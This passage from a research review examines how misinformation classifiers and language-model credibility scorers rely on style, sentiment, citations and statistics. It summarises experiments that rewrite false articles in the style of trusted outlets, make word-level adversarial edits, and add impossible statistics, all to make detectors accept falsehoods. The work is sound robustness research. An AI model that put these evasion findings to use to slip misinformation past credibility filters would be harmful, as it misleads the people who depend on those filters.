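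In a second test, they added and removed "not" or "no" in *New York Times* articles, which reverses a statement but hardly changes its style. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article, barely better than chance, and 65% of the time with ten. Schuster and colleagues' explanation for both results is that people's language shifts when they deceive, but a language model produces the same style whether or not the content is true.

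### Reversing the link between feature and label

*Truth over Tricks*, by Wan and colleagues, is the broadest measurement of which features trained classifiers pick up. It covers seven misinformation detectors. Two are general language models, Mistral and Llama 3, which label claims as true or false without training for the task. The other five are trained classifiers. Two of these are built on the text encoders BERT and DeBERTa, and three use methods meant to reduce bias. CMTR summarises the text first, while DISC and CATCH are designed to separate causes of the label from incidental features.

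Of the 16 datasets, 14 already existed. The team built the other two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, so that a classifier could tell true statements from false ones only by the facts they stated. They took questions with known answers, had Llama-3-8B supply a short, plausible wrong answer to each, and turned the right and wrong answers into statements using the same grammatical rules. A typical false item would be "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki." On these two datasets, the detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

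In their first series of experiments, Wan and colleagues used differences already present in the datasets. Separate tools categorised each text by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic (two groups of four subjects) and perplexity (above or below the median). For each feature, the researchers then split the texts so that its link with the label in the training set was reversed in the test set. They compared the results with those from training on a random sample.

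DeBERTa lost accuracy on Pheme when sentiment was reversed. This is one of 64 such comparisons for that classifier. The table includes all 64 in its counts and gives one of the larger drops in accuracy for each feature.

| Feature reversed | Datasets where accuracy fell | Unchanged | Rose | Example | Random training | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 13 | 1 | 1 | MultiLingual, 35 test items | 68.6% | 25.7% |
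| Style | 8 | 5 | 3 | Twitter15, 32 test items | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Topic | 12 | 2 | 2 | Tianchi, 57 test items | 80.7% | 35.1% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 1 | 1 | GossipCop, 43 test items | 79.1% | 25.6% |

Perplexity lowered accuracy most consistently, and subjective or neutral style least. For sentiment, the change on one dataset is undefined. The individual figures are uncertain because sorting left very few items to test. On Pheme, correct answers fell from 26 to 9 out of 29, and two of the style tests had only two items each. Wan and colleagues also report the best of five runs.

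Reversing style took DeBERTa's accuracy on NQ-Misinfo to 0%, but this most dramatic figure probably has little to do with style. Nearly all bare factual statements are neutral, so the sorting probably left almost only false items in the training data and almost only true ones in the test data. A classifier that labeled every item false would then score about 0%, even if it had learned nothing about style.

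### Injected shortcuts

The second series avoids the shortage of test items by creating the feature through rewriting. Llama-3-8B rewrote each text in contrasting versions: positive and negative, formal and informal, or simply and complexly worded. A "vanilla" condition used three general kinds of rewriting. The model also wrote as a young or an old person in one condition, and as a man or a woman in another. Wan and colleagues used one version for the true training items and the other for the false ones, then reversed the pairing in the test. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 16 datasets.

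| Feature reversed | BERT | DeBERTa | CMTR | DISC | CATCH | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Vanilla rewriting | 17.3 | 11.2 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
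| Author's age | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Author's gender | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

A classifier that had learned nothing would get about half the answers right. The trained ones do far worse because the test reverses the link between tone and truth. Suppose that every true training passage is formal and every false one informal, and that the test passages are the opposite. A classifier that relied on tone alone would get every training passage right and every test passage wrong.

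A classifier might also follow tone on a share *q* of passages and judge the rest by content with accuracy *a*. Its accuracy on the reversed test would then be

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a$$

DeBERTa scored 80.2% with ordinary training and 6.7% with tone reversed. Taking *a* as 0.802 gives a *q* of about 0.92, so under these simple assumptions DeBERTa followed tone on about nine passages in ten. This estimate is rough because a classifier that can separate its training data by tone has little left to learn from the content, so *a* may be lower.

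Three human judges could reliably tell formal versions from informal ones and simple versions from complex ones, but they could not tell the young author from the old or the man from the woman. The rewriting for age and gender had failed, leaving no feature for the classifiers to learn, so the figures for these two traits don't show that trained classifiers disregard who seems to have written a text.

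To check whether rewriting had kept the facts, the judges also had to distinguish a text paired with its own rewrite from two unrelated texts, and they were correct about 91% of the time. The test is easy, and a rewrite with one altered date would still pass. Some vanilla rewrites did add invented details, but a few changed facts would hardly explain a fall from 80% to 7%.

### Why the untrained models barely moved

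Mistral and Llama 3 received no training data, so they were not exposed to the correlation that the test reversed. They also started at 53.9% and 58.8%, so their scores could drop only slightly before reaching chance.

The steady figures can't show whether language models are robust to shortcuts, although Wan and colleagues read them as a sign that they are. Each figure is an average over two pairings, one in which the true test passages are formal and one in which the false ones are. A model that called every formal passage true would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. An average of 54% is therefore compatible with either a strong preference for formal text or none. Detecting such a preference would require reporting the two pairings separately.

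### What the trained classifiers had learned

To see what DeBERTa had learned from the sentiment-skewed data, Wan and colleagues tested it on sentiment classification. They drew 2,000 texts from each of two standard datasets labelled positive or negative, and measured how accurately the misinformation classifier sorted them before and after its training. Its accuracy rose by up to 26.7%, although its training data had no sentiment labels. It improved because sentiment separated "true" from "false" texts in that data.

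These experiments trained only a small network on top of a fixed DeBERTa encoder. The encoder's vectors must therefore already have contained the sentiment information, which the small network learned to use as a sign of truth. A classifier whose encoder is also trained, like the one Zhou and colleagues built for news, has more capacity to learn such features.

A developer who tested the classifier on a random held-out part of the skewed data would have missed the problem, because the test items would have had the same pairing of feature and label as the training items. On AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines, the team replaced a growing share of the training items with items that paired features with labels as the test set did. Accuracy rose steeply and approached 100% for most of the injected features when the two pairings matched completely.

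Calibration also got much worse for most of the trained classifiers. Their confidence rose as their accuracy fell, so it gave no warning of their errors.

These experiments create harsher conditions than an outside attacker can impose on a finished classifier. Wan and colleagues controlled the training data and made the feature a perfect predictor, whereas someone who restyles a passage changes only the text to be scored. In most of the original datasets, true and false items also had similar distributions of all four built-in features, so a classifier trained on that data has less to gain from any one of them than DeBERTa had from tone. This is less reassuring for classifiers trained on source-level labels, because publishers differ in style much more consistently than true and false rumours do.

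### The words language models associate with credibility

A prompted scorer has no labelled training set to inspect, but researchers can ask it to give reasons for its ratings. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the homepages of 2,302 news outlets to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model rated each outlet reliable or unreliable and listed keywords to justify the rating, keywords on the page that had determined the rating, and keywords summarising the page.

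The justifications included "local news", "factual reporting", "neutral tone" and "transparency" for reliable outlets, and "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy theories" for unreliable ones. The decisive words on the pages rated unreliable included "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "natural cures". The summary keywords were much the same for both groups, so the models described similar subject matter and justified different ratings by how the pages presented it.

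The keywords a model gives as reasons for a rating may not be what produced it. Loru and colleagues found a sign of this when they gave models only a news site's web address, without its homepage. Gemini's F1 against the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites, was 0.78 without the homepage and 0.85 with it, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.77 and 0.79. Most of the agreement with the experts could therefore have come from what the models already associated with the outlet's name. Passages in a RAG index often lack a web address, so a scorer can't use those associations unless the text names its source.

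The later version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compares six models with experts and ordinary people. It concludes that the models often match expert ratings but may do so through word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning about the case. It calls the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification.

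### Evidence that style matters less

Two studies of language models point the other way. In the older one, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it across all the opposing paragraphs. For a "yes" paragraph and a question *q*,

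$$\text{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of "no" paragraphs for question *q*, *f* is the model's answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The team ran each pair in both orders because models tend to favour text in a particular position in the prompt.

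The researchers tested five models from 2023: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with the win rate, and sentiment and perplexity correlated only weakly. Similarity between the paragraph and the question correlated strongly with the win rate in every model but GPT-4. The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared the effect with that of adding a harmless closing line thanking the reader. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text to sound objective or technical made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially.

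So these models gave little weight to the cues in the toy model when choosing between two conflicting texts. They may still use those cues when scoring credibility, because an estimator that reads a passage without the question can't take relevance to the question into account. When Wan, Wallace and Klein asked the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with the win rates, so the two measure different things, at least in models of that generation. Newer models may also choose differently between conflicting texts, since the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested adopted false conclusions most often from documents written as research papers.

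In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked models much closer to current ones to give a verdict on each article, as a prompted scorer does. All the articles in the main comparison were real. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the celebrity stories fake but only 7.4% of the hard news, and GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the celebrity stories and 12.1% of the hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap between the two kinds of news.

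When Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity stories as hard news, neither DeepSeek nor GPT-5.2 classified them more accurately, which suggests that the gossipy tone was not to blame. DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10%, with three errors corrected and three new ones. GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%, with two of its 11 errors corrected and seven new ones. A split at least as lopsided as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so even the direction of GPT-5.2's change is uncertain.

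The rewrites were also about 40% shorter than the originals and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. The loss of checkable detail may have offset any gain from a more sober tone. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original prompt on 249 real stories that DeepSeek had called fake, with the randomness setting at zero, it called 94 of them real. With that much variation, an experiment on 50 articles could miss a moderate effect of style.

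Still, the result could also be explained by some models' bias against the topic, since the rewriting changed the tone but kept the focus on celebrities' private lives. In 85 errors that Lai coded by hand, the models' stated reasons were most often that private matters are impossible to verify or that entertainment reporting is inferior journalism, though a third of the cases fitted neither pattern. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 errors without making it miss more fake stories. The same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 errors for GPT-5.2.

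Lai tested whether a sober style keeps classifiers from giving true stories low credibility scores. We can't infer from this whether the style also raises the scores of false stories, because a model may give a true celebrity story a low score for its subject and still give a high score to a false claim written like a news report.

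## Rewriting a false passage in the style of a trusted source

Researchers test whether an authoritative style makes a classifier label false articles as real by having a language model rewrite the articles in the style of a respected outlet, then comparing the classifier's labels before and after. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) introduced the version of this test that later studies build on. One article in the study falsely claimed that cannabis oil treats cancer. A RoBERTa classifier trained on news labelled the original as fake but two restyled versions as real.

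For a retrieval system, the most useful result would be how far restyling raises the scores of false passages:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\bigl[s(r(x)) - s(x)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is a set of false passages, *r*(*x*) is the restyled version of passage *x*, and *s* is the credibility score. If the average score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after restyling, the lift is 0.2.

The main studies tested classifiers that label news articles real or fake. They restyled both true and false articles and mostly report a single accuracy figure for the two. A drop in that figure doesn't show how many more false articles passed as real, because it also includes true articles labelled fake. Only the first kind of error puts misinformation into a retrieval system's answer.

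### Checking that the claims survived

If a rewrite drops the false claim, the new text may be accurate. A classifier that then labels it real is correct, but the test counts that label as an error.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the central claim of one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 found support in 86% to 89% of the pairs they checked. The check is limited because it covers only the central claim and GPT-3.5 was judging its own rewrites. The pairs also came from a set of training articles rewritten in an objective tone, not from the test articles rewritten in the style of particular outlets. Rewriting can also soften a claim without removing it. In one example, photos of someone smoking marijuana became photos of her "allegedly" smoking it.

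People can check rewrites more closely, but on fewer articles. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had an expert compare 30 rewrites with their originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. LLaMA-3.1-8B, given the same pairs, agreed only moderately with the expert (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

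Restyling also replaces a person's wording with a machine's, which could affect a classifier whatever the style. Das and Dodge (2025) measured something close to this effect in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*. Three language models paraphrased true and false items about COVID-19 without a target style, and the F1 of 17 classifiers fell by 0.8 to 6.8 points. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on a set of politicians' statements with six grades of truth, but the classifiers already did badly there, with F1 scores of about 0.2. Some paraphrases also changed the sentiment of the text even though a standard similarity measure rated them close to the original, so the paraphrasing was not purely neutral.

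Lost claims or machine wording could therefore explain a drop of a few points after restyling, but not a drop of 20 or 30 points.

### False news as CNN, true news as a tabloid

Wu and colleagues used three datasets, each half true and half false. PolitiFact has 450 political articles, and GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities. LUN has 7,500 articles, in which reliable news counts as true and satire, hoaxes and propaganda count as false. The team set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the false test articles in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

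They tested three prompted language models and ten classifiers that had been trained only on ordinary articles. The table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the real and fake classes) in per cent, before and after restyling. SAFE is an older type of neural network, used here in a text-only version.

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
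| DeBERTa (trained) | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |
| SAFE (trained) | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| InstructGPT (prompted) | 64.6 → 43.9 | 50.4 → 41.3 | 68.2 → 56.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B (prompted) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The paper reports that F1 fell by up to 38%. This figure is the 38-point drop of LLaMA2-13B, a prompted model, on LUN. The largest drop for a trained classifier was 32 points, also on LUN. On GossipCop, the trained classifiers lost only 3 to 6 points, which is small enough that paraphrasing or lost claims could explain it.

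Wu and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on LUN are so vulnerable because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, which the classifiers learn to rely on. They add that the publishers in LUN's test set do not appear in its training set, but they also describe the split as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both.

Adding four labelled articles to GPT-3.5's prompt hardly helped. Its F1 on the restyled articles rose from 42.1% to 42.4% on PolitiFact and from 59.6% to 60.3% on LUN.

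### Wrong with high confidence

Singh and colleagues ran the same restyled articles through three newer open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, without training them for the task. Each model read an article and chose A or B, where one letter meant real and the other fake. The researchers varied which letter meant real, so that a bias toward choosing A would not look like a bias toward answering "real". They took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence.

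Wu and colleagues also rewrote false articles in the style of *The New York Times* and true ones in the style of *The Sun*, a British tabloid, so the test sets came in four versions. In the table, "accuracy kept" is the average accuracy on the four sets divided by the original accuracy, and the "hardest set" is the one with the lowest accuracy. The last two columns give the calibration error on the original articles and its average rise after restyling.

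| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy kept | Accuracy on hardest set | Original calibration error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 0.60 | 33.3% | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, LUN | 86.9% | 0.56 | 37.1% | 0.016 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GossipCop | 59.6% | 0.62 | 32.8% | 0.173 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PolitiFact | 76.7% | 0.57 | 32.2% | 0.182 | 0.353 |
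| Qwen2.5-7B, LUN | 88.7% | 0.60 | 40.7% | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GossipCop | 62.3% | 0.58 | 31.4% | 0.289 | 0.269 |
| Mistral-7B, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 0.69 | 36.7% | 0.075 | 0.255 |
| Mistral-7B, LUN | 77.3% | 0.65 | 40.3% | 0.048 | 0.254 |
| Mistral-7B, GossipCop | 58.5% | 0.69 | 35.7% | 0.176 | 0.228 |

LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on LUN fell from 86.9% to 37.1% on the hardest of the four sets, and averaged about 49% across all four. The PolitiFact figures are less certain because that test set has only 90 articles.

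A model that could no longer tell true from false would score about 50%, since half the articles are true. On the hardest set, every model scored significantly lower than that on every dataset, probably because the models still used style as evidence and the test had made style indicate the wrong answer.

Singh and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see where the confidence came from. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is turned into an answer. The logit lens applies that final step to the output of each earlier layer too, which gives a provisional answer and a confidence at every layer. On the original articles, LLaMA-3-8B's answer emerged at around layer 22 of 32. Its confidence at first exceeded its accuracy, but the last layers lowered it. On restyled articles this correction failed, and confidence stayed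 near 0.95 while accuracy remained at or below chance. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Lurid truths or sober falsehoods

None of these figures separates the true articles from the false ones, but comparing the four test sets partly does. Wu and colleagues report the following macro-F1 scores for two of their models on LUN.

| Style of true articles | Style of false articles | RoBERTa | LLaMA2-13B |
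|---|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* | CNN | 52.5% | 32.6% |
| *National Enquirer* | *New York Times* | 53.6% | 33.0% |
| *The Sun* | CNN | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| *The Sun* | *New York Times* | 69.5% | 51.3% |

Changing the respected outlet that the false articles imitated barely affected the score, but changing the tabloid that the true articles imitated moved it by 16 to 18 points. Much of the damage on LUN therefore depended on the style in which the true articles were rewritten.

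Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on LUN was about 37% on the two sets that used the *Enquirer* and about 59% on the two that used *The Sun*. These figures put limits on what happened to each kind of article. Let *t* be the share of true articles the model called real and *f* the share of false articles it called fake. The test has equal numbers of each, so accuracy is the average of *t* and *f*. For the two sets in which the false articles imitate CNN, *f* is the same:

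$$0.37 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(t_{\text{Enquirer}} + f), \qquad 0.59 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(t_{\text{Sun}} + f)$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the share of true articles the model accepted was 44 percentage points lower in the *Enquirer*'s style than in *The Sun*'s. Since a share is always between 0 and 1, *f* must be between 0.18 and 0.74.

On the original articles, an accuracy of 86.9% means that *t* and *f* were each at least 0.74. The *Enquirer*'s style must therefore have lowered accuracy on the true articles by at least 18 points, because $t_{\text{Enquirer}}$ can be no higher than 0.56. The range for the false articles is too wide to be much use. Given the published accuracies, the model may have caught about 74% of them both before and after the rewriting, or its catch rate may have fallen from nearly 100% to 18%.

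### When every article gets the same style

Singh and colleagues also tested rewrites that gave true and false articles the same tone. Wu and colleagues had made these to train a more robust classifier. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each training article in four tones: objective, neutral, sensational and emotional.

The objective and neutral versions did little harm. Calibration error changed by −0.03 to +0.10 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy rose slightly on GossipCop. With the sensational and emotional versions, calibration error rose by 0.22 to 0.40 and accuracy fell to 58–83% of its original value.

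A sober style could help false articles pass as true without changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 true articles and 80 of 100 false ones. After neutral rewriting, it classifies more articles of both kinds as true, so it gets 90 of the true ones and 70 of the false ones right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but ten more false articles pass. Singh and colleagues say that separate results for true and false articles are needed to distinguish such a shift from no effect, but they did not publish them.

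They also point out that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites and that its sensational articles may sound unusually alike. Such text might also confuse a model on any task. The team could have tested this by asking the models to name the topic of the same articles, but left that experiment for later.

### Separate results for true and false articles

Tahmasebi and colleagues do give separate counts for a closely related model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They had a language model rewrite the PolitiFact and GossipCop test articles with neutral, positive or negative sentiment and recorded how each verdict changed. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of articles that LLaMA-3.1-8B classified as real.

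| Version | PolitiFact, true | PolitiFact, false | GossipCop, true | GossipCop, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 51% | 80% | 66% |
| Neutral | 89% | 64% | 80% | 75% |
| Positive | 73% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Negative | 71% | 33% | 46% | 36% |

On GossipCop, this model accepted 8 percentage points more of the false articles after they were rewritten in a neutral tone, while its acceptance of true articles did not change. Rewriting in a positive or negative tone had an effect about four times as large, cutting the acceptance of true articles by 30 to 34 points.

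More individual verdicts changed than the totals show. Of the 267 false GossipCop articles that LLaMA-3.1-8B had caught, it called 128 real after neutral rewriting. But it also caught 62 that it had previously missed, so the number of false articles it missed rose by 66 out of 792. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. On PolitiFact the corresponding numbers are 10 and 4, too few to be sure of the direction.

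The 128 matters more than the net figure to an attacker, however, who has reason to restyle only the false articles that a classifier catches. If the GossipCop results carried over, nearly half of those articles would pass after restyling.

Trained classifiers may not favor neutral text in this way. A DeBERTa classifier trained on GossipCop caught 87% of the false articles after neutral rewriting but accepted only 55% of the true ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues do not give its separate results on the originals, so we can't tell how much the rewriting changed these rates. Perhaps a neutral tone is a weak sign of truth in a dataset where most of the true stories are gossip too.

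In another test, the team rewrote the true articles in a negative tone and the false ones in a positive tone. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on PolitiFact fell from 81.3% to 59.8%, while LLaMA-3.1-8B's fell only from 72.7% to 67.7%. The table suggests that LLaMA lost less because it distrusted both positive and negative articles, so the rewriting gave the false ones little advantage. Its small loss therefore doesn't show that it ignored tone.

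### Why prompted models looked robust in *Truth over Tricks*

Changes of tone barely affected the prompted models that Wan and colleagues tested, whereas those in the studies above lost much of their accuracy. Wan and colleagues averaged two opposite pairings of style and truth, so a preference for one style could cancel out. In Wu and colleagues' test, all the false articles sound like a newspaper and all the true ones like a tabloid, so a model that judged by style alone would score 0%. Singh and colleagues' models could also lose more accuracy, since they started at up to 89%, while those of Wan and colleagues started near chance.

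The test by Wu and colleagues was the milder one for trained classifiers, because their classifiers were trained on ordinary articles rather than on data with a built-in link between style and label. None of these classifiers scored below 50% macro-F1.

### Changing a few words

An older kind of attack replaces only single words or short phrases until the classification changes. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, note that changing one word can be enough. But earlier methods could need several thousand attempts on a single text, and human reviewers found that these methods often changed the meaning of a whole phrase.

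TREPAT takes its replacements from a language model's rephrasings. Its developers tested it with BODEGA, a framework that covers propaganda, fact-checking, rumours and hyperpartisan news. They attacked classifiers ranging from an older neural network to fine-tuned versions of BERT and of Google's Gemma with up to 7 billion parameters. With a limit of 50 attempts per text, TREPAT did better than earlier methods, especially on long news articles.

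BODEGA's main score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the verdict changed, how similar the edited passage is to the original in meaning, and how similar it is in spelling. A successful edit with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72, and a failed one scores 0. Restyling would score low even if it always changed the verdict, because it changes most of the spelling.

A word-level attacker needs to see the classifier's response to each attempt, so a system can hinder the attack by keeping its scores private and limiting repeated submissions. Neither measure would have stopped the restyling by Wu and colleagues, who rewrote each article without querying the classifier.

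### Newer models

The prompted models in these tests of restyled falsehoods are GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may recognise more false claims whatever the style.

Lai's style swap used more recent models, but only true stories. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely labeled these fake, before or after rewriting, but a model that labels nearly everything true would do the same. Lai did test DeepSeek-V3.2 on 347 fake entertainment stories, and it detected just 51% of them, even though nobody had restyled them.

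## Adding citations, statistics and institutional names

Restyling changes many features of a passage at once. Other experiments add a single kind of cue, such as a confidence interval, a citation or the name of an institution. Nearly all test general language models, and none tests the credibility estimator of a RAG system.

The experiments also differ in whether they collect a credibility score, record which of several sources a model relies on, or record only its final answer. A cue can affect one of these measures without affecting another. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer's reliability about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when a label attributed it to them than when the label named another source. When asked to correct wrong answers, the models corrected all of them under both labels.

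### Statistics and descriptions of method

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) examines the effect of statistics in the most detail. In each trial, a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, then gives its own estimate. The sources are a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party. The number is a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The analyst's message comes in six versions, from a bare claim to a full description of the method with statistics. Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

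They measured reliance on the analyst with the Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a position. The SPI is 0 when the model's estimate matches that average and 1 when it matches the analyst's. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91.

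In one version of the message, the method is sound but the statistics are impossible. For a retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.7 percentage points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

The analyst instead reports an interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, but an interval that narrow would require about 8 million customers. In the advertising scenario, the analyst compares two groups of seven regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two such groups, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although noise in the measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75.

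When the analyst alone disagreed with the other sources, the SPI averaged 0.56 across the six models with valid statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones. The description of the method accounted for most of this influence. Valid statistics added some more, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones did:

$$\frac{\text{SPI}_{\text{impossible}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{method only}}}{\text{SPI}_{\text{valid}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{method only}}} \approx 0.74$$

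A model that checked the figures would have given the impossible ones no extra weight at all.

A precise number might pull a model's estimate toward it even if the model does not treat the source as credible. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which of the four sources they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

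| Analyst's message | Trials in which the model chose the analyst |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7–36% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 62–98% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | 26–78% |
| Unsuitable method, no statistics | 16–64% |

The unsuitable methods are real techniques unrelated to the question, such as an econometric test offered in support of a disease estimate. Mentioning them barely increased the analyst's influence on the models' numerical estimates. It also had little effect on which source the models chose, except with OLMo, which produced the 78% and the 64%. No other model chose the analyst in more than 37% of these trials.

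### Finding a flaw and using it

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models the analyst's claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted how often a model named the specific flaw. The next table compares this rate with the analyst's share of influence in the four-source chat. A source's influence is how far the model's estimate moves when that source changes sides. Equal weighting would give each source a 25% share.

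| Scenario and model | Flaw named in review | Share, method only | Share, valid statistics | Share, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Advertising, Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Advertising, Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Advertising, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
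| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The average is 74%, but the results varied widely between scenarios. In the retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, these three models gave the impossible interval almost no extra weight, although they didn't penalise the analyst for it. In the advertising scenario, they rarely found the flaw even when asked to review the claim, so they had no criticism to apply in the chat. The two Claude models in the disease scenario provide the best evidence that models can detect a flaw and still fail to act on it. Opus named the flaw in 96% of reviews, yet the analyst had more influence with the impossible correlation than with a valid one.

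The models' written reasoning shows the same failure. In the retention scenario, Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of trials and endorsed the analyst anyway in 48% of those. Opus questioned it in 15% and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. In the other two scenarios, no model questioned the statistics in more than about 6% of trials.

To look for the cause, Pradhan and Goley trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Qwen and OLMo. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. During the chat task, a probe for telling suitable from unsuitable methods had an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for telling valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the model read only the claim, the statistics probe scored 0.87 and 0.88, so a signal about validity seems to disappear when the model has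 to compare several sources. The last two figures are inflated because they count a probe that gets every case backwards as a success, and several probes involving the disease scenario got every case backwards.

Presentation mattered most when no other source agreed with the analyst, and it had almost no effect on Qwen's estimate when most other sources did. A single false passage among several true ones also disagrees with all the others, and that is the situation in which a good description of method helps most.

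A prompted scorer might catch more of these flaws than a model that has to combine sources, because it reads one passage at a time, as the models did in the statistical review. But it would need a prompt that covers the statistics. If it also flagged valid claims, it would need a finer scale than "credible" or "not credible".

### Telling the model to check

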